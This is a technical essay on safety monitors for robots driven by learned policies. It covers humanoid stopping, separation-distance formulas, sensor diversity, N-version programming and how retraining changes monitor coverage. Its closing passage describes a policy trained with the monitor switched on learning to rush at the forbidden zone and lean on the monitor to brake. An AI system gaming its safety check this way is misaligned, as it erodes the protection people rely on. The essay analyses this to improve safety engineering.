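Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that the company first relied on a remote emergency stop for its humanoid robot, Digit, and then added an external safety controller. But when communication with that controller failed, the robot fell over, so the safety system itself created a hazard. Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this stop keeps the actuators powered until the robot can stop without falling. The company still kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

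In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, and Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall if it loses power. But the robot must balance to get down safely, so the safety monitor's independence from the task controller depends on what controls that movement.

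If the controller being monitored also performs the stop, one fault can both make a stop necessary and prevent it from working. For example, a corrupted estimate of the robot's tilt could make it stumble and then kneel in the wrong direction. A separate fallback controller on safety-rated hardware avoids this only if it has its own tilt sensor or a dependable check on the shared one. It still needs the same legs, drives and battery. Because the robot needs power to stop safely, a total power failure is dangerous, and the power supply is part of the safety function. The balance controller is also part of it and must meet the required PL or SIL.

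### A learned monitor for humanoid stops

Even a good fallback controller cannot stop a robot safely from every posture. Sun, Pan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict when a stop would succeed in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026). They used a Unitree G1 humanoid that picked an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. One learned policy did the task, and another, the fallback, brought the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a default position, without accounting for nearby objects.

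The researchers recorded the robot's state at many moments during the task, loaded each state into a simulator and ran the fallback policy from there. They labelled a state safe if the simulated robot reached the stance without falling or colliding, and unsafe otherwise. They trained the network to predict the label from the state, then collected more samples where its errors were large. With about 7,300 samples collected this way, the network caught 87.9% of unsafe states in simulation. With evenly spaced samples, it caught 78.3% using a similar number and 89.2% using about 12,600.

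A threshold determines how readily the network classes a state as unsafe. Catching more unsafe states also means more false alarms.

| Threshold | Unsafe states caught | Safe states correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.38% | 62.05% |
| 0.51 | 96.46% | 88.32% |
| 0.53 | 94.05% | 93.58% |
| 0.57 | 81.52% | 98.86% |

On five new task runs by the real robot, the network flagged 94.1% of unsafe states and correctly classified 70.0% of safe ones as safe. The labels came from simulated stops from the recorded states, so these figures do not show how often the real robot would have fallen. If every alarm triggered a stop, the robot would rarely finish its task, because the network raised false alarms in 30% of safe states.

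In most of the unsafe states in the simulated test, too, the robot hit something during the stop rather than losing its balance. The upper body typically collided while the legs stayed still, and the risk was highest when the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The network may therefore have learned mainly where the obstacles were. When the researchers raised the friction in the simulation, the abrupt stop began to tip the robot over its feet, and the share of unsafe states that the monitor caught fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. High floor friction is thus a common cause that makes the stop more likely to fail and the monitor more likely to miss the failure.

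Sun and colleagues argue that catching over 99% of unsafe states satisfies the risk reduction required for SIL 2. This resembles the rule for functions that have to act at most once a year, which at SIL 2 may fail in up to one demand in 100. A walking robot needs its monitor all the time, so the limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour applies instead. Suppose the robot enters an unsafe state that requires an emergency stop once every 100 hours. If the monitor misses 0.62% of these states, it fails 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is 62 times the limit. At the 5.9% missed in the real robot's runs, the rate is 590 times the limit. A high accuracy score also doesn't satisfy SIL 2's other requirements.

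By the time the network correctly classifies a state as unsafe, a stop from that state will probably fail. A useful monitor must warn while the robot can still stop, and accuracy on individual states does not measure how early the warning comes. Sun and colleagues leave the logic for switching to the fallback controller to future work.

### The planned standard, ISO 25785-1

ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have legs or wheels, but they must work in industrial settings that exclude or restrict the public. A second part will cover how integrators build applications around these robots.

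According to the proposal for the standard, published by the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial workplaces.

Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a component maker taking part in the work. This suggests publication around mid-2028. By June 2026 the text had reached consultation as a committee draft, an early stage. The next stage is a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, followed by a vote on a final draft (ISO, 2026). The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that started in January 2026.

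Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, and notes that the international safety standards for these robots are still in development.

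## Using different kinds of sensor to detect people

The example monitor enforces the same limits whether or not anyone is near the arm, so the joint encoders provide all the live measurements it needs. However, the arm is limited to 250 mm/s even in an empty workshop. Other monitors allow higher speeds when people are farther away. These monitors also have to detect people, which is much harder than measuring joint angles, and the sensors that do this may fail in the same conditions as the policy's cameras.

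### Speed and separation monitoring

Standards call this method speed and separation monitoring. According to NIST, the US standards institute, it prevents contact between a moving robot and an operator by limiting the robot's speed and keeping an adequate distance between them. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum distance as

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + C + Z

Here vₕ is the speed at which the person approaches the robot, and vᵣ is the speed at which the robot approaches the person. Tᵣ is the time the sensor and robot take to react, Tₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is its braking distance. C allows for a hand that reaches past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it. Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

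*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 1.0 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.2 s, then takes another 0.5 s to stop, braking at 2 m/s².

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the robot stops | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) | 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
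| Robot's braking distance | 1.0² / (2 × 2.0) | 0.25 m |
| Reach and measurement errors | – | 0.33 m |
| **Total** | | **1.90 m** |

With the other figures unchanged, the distance for a robot speed of v is S = 0.65 + v + v²/4. At 0.25 m/s, the robot needs 0.92 m. The monitor can also use the formula to calculate the highest speed allowed at a given distance. If the nearest person is 1.5 m away, the robot may move at up to 0.72 m/s, and if the person is closer than 0.65 m, the robot must stand still.

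*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler rule for a cell with a laser scanner. The robot stops when a person enters an inner protective field and runs at normal speed when the surrounding warning field is empty. Between the two boundaries, its speed increases linearly with the person's distance. If the boundaries were at 0.65 m and 1.90 m, this rule would allow 0.68 m/s at 1.5 m, slightly less than the formula allows.

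The person's own movement makes up more than half of the 1.90 m, so the distance depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small, which would shorten the distance in the example above to 1.34 m. The usual assumption of 1.6 m/s has some experimental support. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) describes a study in which the movements of 20 people working beside a virtual robot confirmed the figure.

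The required distance also depends on the robot's condition. Yang and colleagues recalculate their example with braking reduced to 1.2 m/s², 60 ms more reaction time and 0.10 m more measurement error. The distance rises from 1.90 m to 2.86 m, and the weaker braking alone accounts for 0.70 m of the increase. A monitor that still used 1.90 m would let the robot run at full speed with a person 2.0 m away, 0.86 m too close.

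### One shared camera

Suppose the integrator lets the example arm move at 1 m/s when the worker is far enough away, and saves money by connecting the monitor to the policy's camera. Sunlight reflects off a steel tray and turns part of the image white, just where the worker is reaching in. The policy keeps moving the robot towards the tray because the worker's arm isn't visible in the image. The monitor receives the same image, so it also fails to detect the worker and allows full speed.

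A dirty lens, darkness, dust, a loose connector or a box in front of the camera would have the same effect.

### Separate cameras

Giving the monitor its own camera removes a loose connector and most local dirt as shared causes of failure. If the two cameras also point in different directions, a single reflection or box is less likely to affect both. Darkness or a cloud of dust can still prevent both from detecting people.

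In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined recordings from two separate forward-facing camera systems, one for automated driving and one for monitoring the fleet. In both, the pedestrian became visible only about 2 seconds before impact. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, 5.2 seconds before. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much further than the fleet camera's video showed, so she became visible late in the recordings because of the cameras' limits as well as the darkness.

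### Sensors based on another physical principle

The monitor can use a sensor that measures distance by timing an echo. A laser scanner sweeps a beam of light around, while a time-of-flight camera lights the whole scene and times the returning light at each pixel. Radar uses radio waves, and ultrasonic sensors use sound. The table shows which conditions can stop both the policy's camera and the monitor's sensor from detecting a person.

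| Condition | One shared camera | Two cameras | Camera and laser scanner or time-of-flight camera | Camera and radar or ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Glare or strong sunlight | Yes | If it reaches both | If it reaches both | No |
| Dust, smoke or fog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Dirty lens or window | Yes | If the dirt reaches both | If the dirt reaches both | Rarely |
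| Solid obstacle | Yes | If it blocks both | If it blocks both | If it blocks both |

A sensor that cannot detect people is dangerous only if it keeps reporting an empty zone. Safety laser scanners normally check their own windows and switch off their outputs when the dirt on them is too thick. Dust close to a scanner often reflects enough light to look like an object. In both cases the arm stops, so dust may reduce the factory's production without endangering anyone.

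Each sensing principle also has its own weaknesses. Thick, soft clothing returns a weak ultrasonic echo, black cloth returns little laser light, and a motionless person may be hard to distinguish from nearby machinery by radar. The policy's camera may work well in all these cases, but the integrator cannot rely on it, because the safety argument assumes no contribution from the policy to avoiding people. The monitor's sensor therefore has to detect people well enough by itself, as well as being different from the policy's.

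### Judging diversity by failure conditions

A laser scanner and a time-of-flight camera both need infrared light to return from the person, so fog or dark clothing weakens both, even if they come from different makers. A camera and an ultrasonic sensor have less in common, but if they are on the same post, a stack of boxes in front of it can hide a crouching worker from both.

If two sensors of different kinds each miss one approaching person in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same person once in a million approaches. If one approach in 10,000 is behind an obstacle that blocks both sensors, the rate at which both miss a person is about 100 times higher. Moving one sensor to the other side of the cell could then help more than replacing it with a third type.

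A designer can also treat hidden space as occupied. When a 3D sensor hangs above a robot, anything large that enters the sensor's view hides the space underneath. DGUV therefore recommends extending the detection zone upwards in a cone to the sensor, so that an object in the cone stops the robot even if it has not reached the zone around the robot.

The space near the floor is harder to protect. An overhead sensor's zone has to end above the floor, or measurement errors would cause the sensor to mistake the floor for an intruder. In a test reported by DGUV, 43 school pupils aged 14 or older tried to crawl under an invisible zone. With the lower edge at 300 mm, 41 succeeded. At 250 mm, 30 of 41 did, and at 200 mm only one did. A horizontal laser beam 300 mm above the floor would leave the same gap, so combining it with an overhead camera would not stop a person from crawling underneath.

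The 2025 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on positioning protective equipment, sets a maximum of 200 mm for sensors that only detect whole-body access. It permits 300 mm if the risk assessment shows this is sufficient.

### What certification shows about detection

Laser scanners that measure in one horizontal plane are commonly used to protect people. Knut Sandven, head of the sensor maker Sonair, argues that they detect legs but can miss a person leaning towards the robot (Wessling, 2026, *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified*). Sandven is promoting an alternative, but his objection applies to the example arm, because its worker stands at the end of the bench and reaches over it.

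exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) rates Sonair's 3D ultrasonic sensor at PL d and SIL 2 with a category 2 architecture. In every billion hours of operation, exida expects 2,951 dangerous hardware failures, of which self-tests would detect 2,801. The 150 undetected failures amount to a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 15% of the PL d limit for the whole safety function.

These figures cover hardware failures, but a sensor can miss a person even when its hardware works. Suppose a worker approaches the arm ten times an hour and the sensor misses one approach in a million because the echo is too weak. That gives 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, about 67 times the certified rate of undetected hardware failures. Neither the certificate nor Wessling's article includes a measurement of how often the sensor misses people.

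Standards require a sensor to detect test pieces of a specified size. Sandven says the existing tests were designed for optical sensors. An ultrasonic sensor depends on how well an object reflects sound, so Sonair had to redefine the tests. It drew on IEC 62998, a newer standard that covers any sensing technology.

The size of the smallest object a sensor can reliably detect affects how far from the robot the sensor must detect people. DGUV calculates this distance for a 3D sensor from a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, a total stopping time of 0.3 s, a position error of 50 mm, that minimum object size and the length of arm that could pass undetected.

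| Smallest detectable size | Undetected reach | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 388 mm | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm | 1,580 mm |

A sensor with 55 mm resolution typically detects the upper arm, so only the forearm and hand can pass undetected. A sensor with 70 mm resolution may miss the whole arm, so the required distance grows by almost half a metre. A much coarser sensor adds only another 130 mm.

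An integrator can collect evidence by running tests in the actual cell. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* provides a test protocol with a list of typical situations to try. The most useful tests of independence use conditions in which the policy's camera already performs badly, such as low sun, dust or a partly hidden worker.

### Sensors that disturb each other

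Vision Systems Design's *3D Ultrasonic Sensing Technology Could Boost Robot Safety Performance* expects robots to carry several types of sensor. Adding sensors can remove a shared cause of failure, but it can also create one. Laser scanners, time-of-flight cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors all transmit signals, and one device can pick up another's signal as if it were an echo of its own.

Sound travels at about 343 m/s. If an ultrasonic sensor receives another sensor's pulse 10 ms after sending its own, it calculates that an object is 343 × 0.010 / 2 = 1.7 m away. If this false object appears inside a protective field, the robot stops needlessly. A strong outside signal is more dangerous if it drowns out a real echo, or if software that removes erratic readings also removes a person's echo.

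Engineers can give the sensors different frequencies, mark each pulse with a code, or make the sensors take turns. Taking turns slows each sensor down. If this adds 50 ms to the reaction time in Yang and colleagues' example, the person and the robot together travel another (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.05 = 0.13 m, which the integrator has to add to the separation distance.

If the two sensors take turns transmitting, the monitor also depends on the policy's sensor stopping when it should. The safety argument must hold whatever the policy's computer does, including making its sensor transmit continuously. The monitor's sensor therefore has to detect any outside signal strong enough to hide a person, and then stop the arm.

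### Emergency braking in the Tempe crash

The Uber car in Tempe was a Volvo XC90 with a factory-fitted system that used radar and a camera to detect people and brake automatically. The system was designed to switch off whenever Uber's automated driving system was in control, partly because of interference.

Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons: their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between braking commands from the two systems.

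In the Uber crash, the car's radar and lidar both detected the pedestrian and its system reported no sensor failures, so radar interference was not the cause. But the software kept changing its classification of her, mostly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discarded her previous positions at each change. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before responding, as designed, to let the human operator take over. The operator had been looking down and steered only 0.02 seconds before impact.

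The car had several kinds of sensor, but their data went to one piece of software that misjudged where the pedestrian was going. Volvo's system had its own sensors and software. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about 70 km/h when the brakes would have come on, while the system's specified limit for pedestrian collisions was 69 km/h.

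The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety redundancy without fully replacing it. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it left Volvo's system on. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies had agreed when each system's braking command would take priority. Both of the original reasons for disabling Volvo's system were therefore real engineering problems, but the companies could solve them while keeping it on.

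### How the monitor can use the policy's perception

The policy's cameras may show a worker walking towards the bench long before the worker reaches the monitor's protective field. The monitor can use this information safely if the policy's requests can only lower the speed limit. As with the tool settings discussed earlier, the monitor enforces the lower of its own limit and the one the policy requests, so its own limit still applies if the policy fails to detect the worker and requests 2 m/s.

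In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens guarded the open side of a two-legged robot's cell with a light curtain, which detects a person who interrupts its beams. The robot's own lidar could also stop it near an obstacle, but they left the lidar out of the safety argument because nobody had established its performance level, its ability to detect its own faults or its independence.

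When measurements of a person are used to raise a limit on the robot's motion, the sensors and software that produce them become part of the safety function. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) measure a person's acceleration to predict how close the person and the robot will come while the robot stops, to avoid the needless stops that simpler, more cautious assumptions cause. The shorter distance this allows between the person and the robot is safe only if the measurements are right.

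In a simplified case, suppose the policy's perception estimates that a person 1.5 m away is approaching at 0.4 m/s. With Yang and colleagues' other figures, the required distance falls from 1.90 m to 1.06 m, so the monitor lets the robot run at 1 m/s. If the person is actually walking at 1.6 m/s, the separation is 0.40 m too short. The shortfall comes from the uncertified speed measurement, not from a fault in the monitor.

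*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) proves a similar one-way property for a monitor's decision logic in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The monitor sorts situations into four risk levels based on distance, speed, force and emergency signals. An additional violation can raise the level but never lower it. An integrator could add the policy's warning as another violation. But the proof does not cover the source of the measurements. If the policy supplied the distance and reported 3 m when the person was 0.5 m away, the monitor could classify the situation as safe and the proof would still hold.

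One-way use still has drawbacks. DGUV warns that unwanted stops give people a reason to tamper with protective equipment. Workers may also get used to the arm slowing down early and walk closer to it. If the policy then fails to detect someone, only the monitor protects them. Because the policy can fail this way, an integrator cannot use its usual slowdowns to justify a smaller protective field.

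The monitor can allow higher speeds when its own safety-rated sensor shows that the warning field is empty. Uncertified perception can also help engineers improve the layout offline. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, cameras track where people usually walk, and software uses the results to propose new field sizes and speeds. An engineer can check each proposal against the distance formula before loading it into the scanner. The new fields must also protect people who take unusual routes.

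## Software diversity and learned policies

A monitor with its own sensors may still fail on the same occasions as the policy. The earlier calculation multiplied the policy's demand rate by the monitor's probability of failure, which is right only if the policy's demands are no harder for the monitor than those in the monitor's tests. Experiments with ordinary programs in the 1980s showed that this kind of assumption can easily fail.

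### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification. The computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority result. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and fail independently, two or more fail on about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers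 then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But the failures clustered, and on some inputs eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

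The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If three versions with this failure rate failed independently, a majority would fail on about 3 × 0.0007² = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ of inputs. The actual average for groups of three was 4 × 10⁻⁵, about 27 times as high. Diversity still helped, because a group of three failed about one-eighteenth as often as a single version.

Many of the faults behind these joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but the same inputs triggered them. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

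#### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, blamed the results on a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He conjectured that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In an experiment at UCLA, his group removed 82 faults from six versions before accepting them, and only one pair of faults was identical.

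In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

Their best evidence came from a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group studied 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The average program failed on 0.6% of inputs, and the average group of three failed on 0.02%. Independent failures would give about 0.011% by the rough calculation used above, so the actual rate was about twice the predicted rate, not 27 times. The amount of dependence evidently varies a great deal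 between projects, so an engineer cannot use one project's figure for another.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure. He argued that if two of three versions give different wrong answers, the system has not produced a wrong output. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Joseph's argument is stronger for a robot arm, which can stop when its programs disagree. A Swedish railway system similarly turned the signals red when its programs disagreed. But a motion monitor's final output is only "stop" or "continue", so two programs that miss the same violation always agree.

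### Difficult inputs

Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the central idea as "difficulty". Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two separate teams both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

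P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the prediction under independence. When some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive, so separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose two teams write a routine that calculates the tool's speed, and 1% of encoder readings are difficult, perhaps because a joint angle jumps from 359 degrees to 0. Each team's program has a 10% chance of failing on a difficult reading and never fails on the others, so each fails on one reading in 1,000 on average. If these failures were independent, both programs would fail on the same reading one time in a million, but the true rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000.

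Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pA and pB are the average failure probabilities. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be zero or negative. For example, one team might calculate speed from the change in each joint angle, which is awkward when an angle jumps from 359 to 0 degrees. The other might first calculate the tool's position using sines and cosines, which do not jump at that point. The second method may have trouble with other readings, but that does little harm if the first method handles them well.

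| Difficult readings for A and B | Readings on which both fail |
|---|---|
| The same 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| A different 1% each, overlapping only by chance | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A different 1% each, with no overlap | None |

Two diverse programs can fail together less often than independence would predict, but engineers rarely know whether a particular pair does. Littlewood and Rushby find ample evidence that diversity improves reliability on average, but very little about how much it improves any particular system. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliability. Showing with 95% confidence that two programs fail together on fewer than one input in 100 million would take about 300 million tests without a joint failure.

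Expert scoring is one way to deal with the lack of data. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapted the beta factor to software in nuclear plants. It weighted diversity heavily and let β range from 0.1% to 99.9%, because redundant devices that run identical software will share most of its failures. That range is more realistic for software than the 0.5% to 5% in the IEC questionnaire, but the scores are still judgements.

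Besides being hard to measure, diversity used to be expensive because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with them again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Versions from one language model could easily fail on the same difficult inputs, as the students' programs did.

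### A complex system paired with a simple one

A motion monitor is a far simpler program than a learned policy, not another version of it. Littlewood and Rushby show that this difference in complexity can justify multiplying probabilities in a way that would be wrong for two complex programs.

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, and its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

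Littlewood and Rushby call a system "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure from its design, however long it runs. They leave random hardware failures out of the calculation. Let pA be the probability that the complex system, A, fails on a demand, and pB the probability that the simple system, B, is imperfect. The proof has four steps:

1. The pair fails only if A and B both fail, which can happen only if A fails and B is imperfect.
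2. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B is either perfect or not, and this is the same on every demand. When pA and pB are known, A's failure on one demand therefore says nothing about whether B is perfect.
4. The probability that the pair fails on a demand is therefore at most pA × pB.

Difficult demands could make an imperfect B more likely to fail, but this result still holds because the second step already assumes that an imperfect B fails.

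With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000. If B were instead a second complex system that failed on 1% of demands, its failures might include every demand on which A fails, in which case the pair would fail on one demand in 1,000.

The 10⁻⁵ is an average over two cases. There is a 99% chance that B's design is perfect, in which case no copy ever fails in this way, and a 1% chance that it has a flaw, which every copy then shares. Operating a thousand arms with the same monitor therefore does not spread this risk.

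#### Uncertainty about the two probabilities

Assessors do not know pA and pB exactly, and the same uncertainty may affect both. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that the developers misunderstood a requirement. If they understood it, pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻³. If they misunderstood it, both are 100 times as high. Multiplying the averages gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, but the average of the products is 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, almost twice as much.

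*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) addresses this problem with a rule that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Under this rule, an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the pair's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

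Littlewood and Rushby's own solution is to add a term, C, for causes that affect both systems. They suggest 10⁻⁵, partly because British nuclear assessors do not accept lower claims for common causes. The total in the example is then

C + pA × pB = 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁵

If better engineering reduced pA and pB to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵.

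#### The result for a robot monitor

For a monitor that supervises a continuously running controller, the corresponding limit is

hazardous events per hour ≤ M + F × pB

where F is the rate at which the controller breaks a limit and M is the rate of dangerous failures from shared mechanisms, such as sensors. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, although they acknowledge that nobody had experience in assessing such a probability. If the policy breaks a limit once in 100 hours, even a pB of 10⁻⁴ gives 10⁻⁶ per hour, the entire PL d limit. The bound is pessimistic, and ISO 13849-1 does not ask for it, because the standard controls design faults through development requirements. But it suggests that a very poor policy is a burden even on a very good monitor.

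### Shared sensors and wrong specifications

Proving the monitor's software correct reduces pB but leaves M unchanged. The earlier estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ wrong encoder zeros per hour belongs in M.

A monitor can also be perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense and still enforce the wrong rule. In 1997, an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 went into a series of stalls. One of its monitors was designed to treat a roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

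A mistake in the specification can also affect both the controller and the monitor. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. The selected computer calculated the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy. A robot would have the equivalent flaw if its monitor could stop it only after the task controller had reported a fault.

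They recommend taking the monitor's rules from the system's safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe, rather than from the controller's own requirements. For the A340, they suggest checking how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have raised an alarm much earlier. The example arm's forbidden zone follows this advice because it is based on where the worker stands.

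### How retraining changes the monitor's effectiveness

Retraining changes how often the policy breaks a limit, but not whether the monitor's design is perfect. If the monitor could handle every possible demand, an integrator would only have to update F.

Many monitors cannot prevent harm on every demand, because a person detector can miss someone or a stop can come too late. Safety then depends on the monitor's coverage, the fraction of demands on which it prevents harm, and this fraction varies with the kinds of demand the policy produces. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) showed in a driving simulator that this dependence can invalidate the usual calculation.

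Researchers saved five versions of a neural network that drove a car, C1 to C5, each at a different stage of training. The monitor was a conventional program that stayed the same throughout. It used lidar, which the network did not, and braked when an obstacle was too close. The researchers ran each version without the monitor in 2,400 situations, until the car crashed or finished the trip. They then replayed the same runs and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash.

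The table gives the results with twice the default number of vehicles on the roads.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| C3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| C4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Network C5 crashed 26% less often than network C2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. Training had removed many of the crashes that the monitor was good at preventing, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. In default traffic, coverage fell from 76% for C2 to 57% for C5, and the two networks were about equally safe with the monitor on.

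C5 with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre, averaged over all four traffic levels. An engineer who measured coverage on C2 and assumed it still applied to C5 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low. The monitor had separate sensors and conventional software, but neither precaution prevented this error.

The simulated car was far worse than any real product, and false alarms could not cause crashes in these tests. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. They conclude that engineers must reassess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) also builds this dependence into its measures by defining a monitor's "safety gain" as the difference between the monitored system and the same system without it. By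 that measure, adding the monitor reduced crashes by 0.52 per kilometre for C2 but only 0.31 for C5.

#### Limits that do not depend on the policy

A robot's designer can avoid much of this problem by basing the limits on what the motors can do rather than on how the current policy behaves. The earlier stopping distance of 18 mm assumed that the tool accelerates at 5 m/s². Suppose that figure came from recordings of the old policy, but the motors can manage 10 m/s². If a retrained policy lunges at full power, the tool reaches 450 mm/s during the monitor's 20 ms reaction time and needs 27 mm to stop. An 18 mm margin would have been enough for the old policy, but under the new one the tool could travel 9 mm into the forbidden zone. A margin based on the motors' full power would cover any lunge a retrained policy could produce.

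This is harder to achieve for a monitor that must detect people. For example, a stack of boxes may hide one corner of the cell from its sensor. If the old policy never moved the arm near that corner, the blind spot would have caused no missed demands, but a new policy might move the arm there all day.

### Training with the monitor active

If engineers train a policy by trial and error with the monitor switched on, the policy adapts to the monitor as part of its environment. In a simulator, a protective stop may carry no penalty, because the software restarts the arm. A policy rewarded for speed could then learn to rush towards the forbidden zone and rely on the monitor to brake.

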